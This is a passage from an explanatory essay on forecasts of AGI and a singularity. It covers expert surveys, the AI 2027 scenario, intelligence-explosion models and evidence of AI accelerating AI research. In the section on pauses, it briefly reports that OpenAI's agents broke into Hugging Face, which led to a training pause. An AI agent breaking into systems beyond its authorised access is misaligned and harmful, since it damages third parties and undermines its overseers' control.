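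Part of the difference comes from how the milestone is defined. To meet the Metaculus definition of AGI, a system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score well on two sets of written and programming questions. It could do all of this and still be unable to run a hospital ward or a law firm. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so.

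Surveys give earlier dates for AGI when they define it less strictly or are more recent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In the poll, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The typical respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2031. More than half of the respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about AI researchers in general.

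### From human-level machines to a singularity

These dates are all for AGI or something close to it, not for the singularity. To derive a singularity date from one of them, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely it is that a singularity would follow and how long that would take.

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years, and a 75% chance that it would within thirty. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included three related questions.

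| Question | Median answer in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Will machines be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI? | 60% |
| Will machine intelligence make global technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times faster, within 30 years of HLMI? | 80% |
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | About even |

The argument in the last row is that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 54% of respondents gave it roughly even or better odds of being correct, compared with 51% in 2016. These answers changed little over six years in which language models improved greatly.

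The respondents thought a great speed-up more likely than vastly superior machines. The two answers are consistent, because the speed-up could come from the explosion of labour that Ord describes.

The 60% answer implies a rough date if we assume that the chance of reaching vastly superior machines is the same every year after HLMI. A 60% chance over thirty years then means even odds after about 23 years. Counting from 2042, that is 2065, just inside the long range. On the same assumption, the 75% answer from Müller and Bostrom's respondents means even odds after 15 years, or 2055 counting from 2040.

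If the chance is the same every year and reaches a total of 75% over thirty years, it is about 9% over the first two, almost exactly what Müller and Bostrom's respondents said. Unlike Good and Vinge, typical respondents thus seem to have expected a long wait, with no higher chance per year at the beginning than later.

Neither 2055 nor 2065 deserves much confidence. The second date combines an answer from 2022 with one from 2024, and medians from separate questions can't strictly be added. People who expect HLMI early may also expect a short gap after it. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters have usually put the time between AGI and superintelligence at a few years or less. Replacing 23 years with three would move the date from 2065 to 2045 without changing the forecast for AGI. The length of this gap therefore matters at least as much as the date the surveys concentrate on.

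The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to asking directly about a singularity. Its panel rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, as a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is for a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

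*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks. A commenter objected that this misreported the answers. The panel had estimated how many of its members would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A member who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", could have answered 25%.

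### How the shorter forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the panels have also made predictions over months and years. They mostly expected events later than they happened, whereas Kurzweil's dated predictions were usually too early.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, experts gave it an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, but two companies' models did it in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar underestimate in programming. The median expert thought the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

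The panel also forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert didn't expect the record to reach eight hours until 2030, although that is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result.

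The same burst of progress could cause several of these misses, so they are not independent. They also don't prove that the panel's AGI dates are too late, since a forecaster can be wrong about tests and right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups may agree about how fast test scores will rise and disagree about what a high score means. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that AGI is decades away, partly because he thinks the tests leave out much of what people do at work.

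## Forecasts from AI that does AI research

Some forecasters think the date of the singularity depends mostly on when AI can take over its own development. AI that did this work could start Good's feedback loop long before any machine could nurse a patient or run a restaurant. Nearly all of these forecasts fall in the short range, and a few fall within the next year or so.

### When a loop runs away

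Good assumed that each redesign would gain enough to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about returns on investment. He wanted each side of the debate to write down the returns curve it believed in and name the historical facts that would refute that curve.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who set the 30% threshold for explosive growth, built a numerical model that included spending on AI, better chips, better software and partial automation. His central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of the economy's mental work and AI that could do all of it. In 2025 he and others at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, looked at software alone, because software can improve without new chip factories.

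Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let E be research effort. In simplified form,

(dS/dt)/S = kE^a / S^b

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant.

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S also doubles the number of artificial researchers. E then grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

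(dS/dt)/S = cS^(a − b)

where c is another constant. Progress accelerates only if a is greater than b, which is the same as saying that r = a/b is greater than one. Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table works through two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
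| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | Just under 3 years | About 10 years |
| All doublings together | About 46 months | No limit |

In the first case, S again follows the hyperbola, with d = 0.2, and becomes infinite after about 46 months. Real software has some maximum efficiency, so its growth would have to slow before then.

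The initial pace of progress matters as much as r. If automating research immediately made progress five times faster, the first doubling would take 1.2 months and the whole series only about nine months. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software separately from r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

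### Estimating r

Forecasters can estimate r without knowing a or b. If software has improved and research effort has grown, each at a steady rate, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case r is the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this rule and collect estimates of both rates. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- or threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The next table shows r calculated from their figures, assuming staff grew 2.5-fold a year.

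| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, if effort means staff | r, if effort means chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The lower growth rates cover only the first stage of training, while the tenfold estimate, from 2026, covers every stage. Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's researchers got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, for which they had unusually good records. The evidence leans slightly towards a runaway, which requires r above one, but defensible methods can also put r below one.

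All of these figures also come from research done by humans, so they apply to AI research done by machines only if adding an artificial researcher helps about as much as adding a human one did.

### Waiting for the experiments

The choice between the two columns of r depends on what limits AI research. A million artificial researchers would help enormously if ideas are scarce, but most of them would be waiting for the same chips if researchers already have more ideas than they can test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and nearly all the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a product.

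Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They answer the objection that training a new model takes months by arguing that more efficient software shortens training too. Their argument works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. One study suggests they can't always. It found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year when tested at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so a researcher who tested only small models would have missed much of the gain. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace extra computing, but their results were inconclusive.

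Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the loop could stall. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can reduce the computing needed for only one of them. Even if that part eventually needs none, the total falls only by half. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop, a pattern they call a "growth spurt".

They also tried to measure how strong the feedback loop is now. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score and on which the best models have been gaining roughly 15 points a year. They calculate that for AI to sustain its own acceleration with no growth in staff or chips, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on what engineers report about their tools, they estimate the actual gain at about 9% and conclude that the feedback is "not currently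 strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger. The shortfall is substantial because these gains compound. Over 15 points, a gain of 15% per point raises productivity eightfold, while 9% raises it less than fourfold.

Runaway self-improvement might be hard to recognise at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above one, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. An epidemic can pass that threshold while cases are still few, and AI research could pass it before anybody sees progress speed up. Progress can also be very fast with the number below one, if companies keep adding money and chips.

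### Task horizons

The equation gives a date only if forecasters specify when AI will start supplying the effort. Most estimate that start date from the task horizons that METR publishes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

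A model's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. That spring, METR put the 50% horizon of the Mythos preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures from January 2026, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year recently, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning this rapidly for much longer. The table projects both growth rates forward from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026.

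| Horizon needed | At tenfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| Ten working years | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2032 |

Nobody knows which row applies to replacing an AI researcher. A project that takes a person a year is mostly a series of shorter tasks, but someone has to notice when the plan has gone wrong.

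The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that a computer can check easily and that need few new ideas. It forecasts a 50% horizon of years or even decades on these tasks by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. On such tasks, an AI can keep trying until its work passes a test. Research often has no such test, so a horizon measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to when AI can choose a good research question.

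### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on task horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others. In it, an AI company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher that August and superintelligence around the end of the year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, not their median. By publication, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028.

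To estimate when the coder would arrive, they took the current horizon and guessed how long a horizon the job would need. They then chose a doubling time and assigned a substantial chance to each doubling being shorter than the last. They added time for the differences between METR's tidy tasks and real work, and allowed for AI speeding up research before the coder arrived. To get from the coder to superintelligence, they estimated how long people alone would take to reach each later milestone and divided by how much faster AI would make the research.

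In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the curve. In one version of the model each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at fifteen minutes or fifteen seconds, so the data hardly affect the date. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. The forecasters expected the curve to steepen because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, but that doesn't establish a figure of 10% or show that the steepening has begun.

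FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Six months after the forecast was published, FutureSearch sided with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought coding agents were much further from working properly.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, which moves the date from March 2027 to March 2028.

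By then, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had replaced both the model and the milestone. The new milestone is an "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The next update, in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

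The forecast date moved later through 2025 and earlier in 2026, but the time remaining until that date has changed less. The scenario put its coder 23 months after publication, and a year later Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was about 26 months away.

Only part of the two-year difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts comes from the model. In its notes on the forecasts, the AI Futures Project attributes most of the rest to "vibes", because Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028 and Lifland doesn't. Later progress depends heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo expects AI to acquire it faster than Lifland does.

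### What company leaders expect

The heads of AI companies have given dates too, usually without a model, and for different events.

| Who, and when | The event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
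| Elon Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than all people together | 2030 or 2031 |
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

The event Amodei forecast comes close to Vinge's criterion, but 2026 was the earliest date he thought possible, so his forecast won't be wrong if the year ends without it. Musk's forecasts have been easier to check. In 2020 he expected AI vastly smarter than people within five years. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that to the end of 2026. OpenAI still had its target in November, when The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted the company as saying it was "making strong progress" towards it.

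All of these people sell AI or raise money for it, but they have also warned about it. In September 2026, 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, another co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, published a paper on the risk of an intelligence explosion. They noted that tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects in mid-2028. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that they thought a year of advances might then take only weeks, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also called the explosion far from certain and said that limits on computing, slow training runs and diminishing returns, among other things, could prevent it.

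### Claims that it has already begun

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing can return, and Altman was dating the start of a process that he thought nobody would reverse. He cited chatbots that were already more capable than people in some ways and AI that was helping scientists build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement. He expected people to get used to each new wonder. None of this requires a mind more intelligent than a human's, so Altman could be right about 2025 even if Vinge's event had not happened.

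Musk posted in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", without defining the term. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave the forecasts in the table, which place AI smarter than any one person in the future. So by Vinge's criterion, Musk himself did not think the singularity had arrived.

In October 2026 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to the blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a later name for Good's loop. Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which is a weaker claim than Clark's about a successor built without people.

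### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Companies now publish figures on AI's role in AI research, and in 2026 an outside group checked some of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, which would distort the trend.

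OpenAI's researchers said that most of the key ideas behind its latest models still came from people. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, also reports that agent work per researcher grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time each day. Over a similar period, OpenAI's models improved by 16.4 index points a year, only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend of 14 for the field.

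On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In 2025 OpenAI defined this level as an effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months.

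Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, in which the overall factor might exceed two. From one of its indicators, METR calculated a factor of 1.97.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points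 out how much the estimated speedup depends on the analysis. The table compares the estimate with figures for individual productivity, including one from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Factor |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Pace of improvement on Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
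| Range across METR's ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Pace when the comparison includes other companies' models | 1.4 |

Part of the drop from 12 to 1.9 is to be expected. If AI made people twelve times faster at half of their work and no faster at the rest, they would get only 1.8 times as much done. The staff estimates are also poor evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier report on the risks of automated research.

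METR says the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, further automation could make progress faster than estimated. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's researchers changed their minds about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

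Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own report. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR's findings came out days before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its products improve themselves. But METR takes no payment for its work, and Anthropic had publicly claimed less than METR found.

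In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says METR's factor of two is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although other measures had fallen behind it. He suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He says sceptics had missed the acceleration because released models alone show steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration shows up clearly only when METR adds models that Anthropic has not released.

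Writing in September without those data, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the explosion was not visible, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures make that reading harder to maintain, but his doubt about a runaway doesn't depend on it. Even with r below one, the pace could double once as companies adopted a useful tool, and then growth would slow as the remaining improvements got harder. To show a runaway, the pace would have to keep rising while staff and computing stayed the same, and both have changed.

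Revenue is a similarly ambiguous signal. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Most of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up.

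AI agents are still weak at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the scientists who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models have appeared since July. But the agents failed at the part of research that task horizons measure worst, and their failure is consistent with what OpenAI's researchers say about where ideas come from.

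Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* He argues that a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His point about testing is the stronger one, because the software model requires enough hardware but not better hardware.

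### Pauses

Companies have also begun to slow themselves down, which curves of past progress don't include. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and in September it paused training of its most capable models again. That month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found that the pace was still about double.

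So far the pauses have caused delays of weeks or months. A lasting slowdown would cause much longer ones. If every company worked at half speed from January 2027, the coder that Kokotajlo forecasts for mid-2028 would arrive at the end of 2029, and the one Lifland forecasts for mid-2030 would arrive at the end of 2033.

### What this means for 2030

About four years remain before Vinge's limit. If METR's factor of two holds, Anthropic will make as much progress in those years as it would have made in eight at its earlier pace.

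If an automated coder arrived in mid-2028, thirty months would remain until the end of 2030, Vinge's date. Suppose AI took over the rest of the research at the same moment, which is a generous assumption, and the first doubling of software efficiency took six months. By the end of 2030, software would be about 180 times as efficient with an r of 1.5, 32 times with an r of 1, and 16 times with an r of 0.67. The disputed values of r change the result only about elevenfold. Even a 180-fold gain would take less than four years if efficiency kept doubling every six months. Whether the singularity arrives by Vinge's date therefore depends more on the size of the initial speed-up than on whether the feedback loop would eventually run away.

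Runaway progress in AI research could also fall short of Vinge's criterion. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter elsewhere, and show that narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones. A machine that did all of OpenAI's research by 2029 might still misjudge people, though it might soon design another machine that judged them correctly.

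In Lifland's median forecast, the coder arrives only six months before the end of the window. Automation would have to make research five times faster from the first day to fit the same 180-fold gain into that time.
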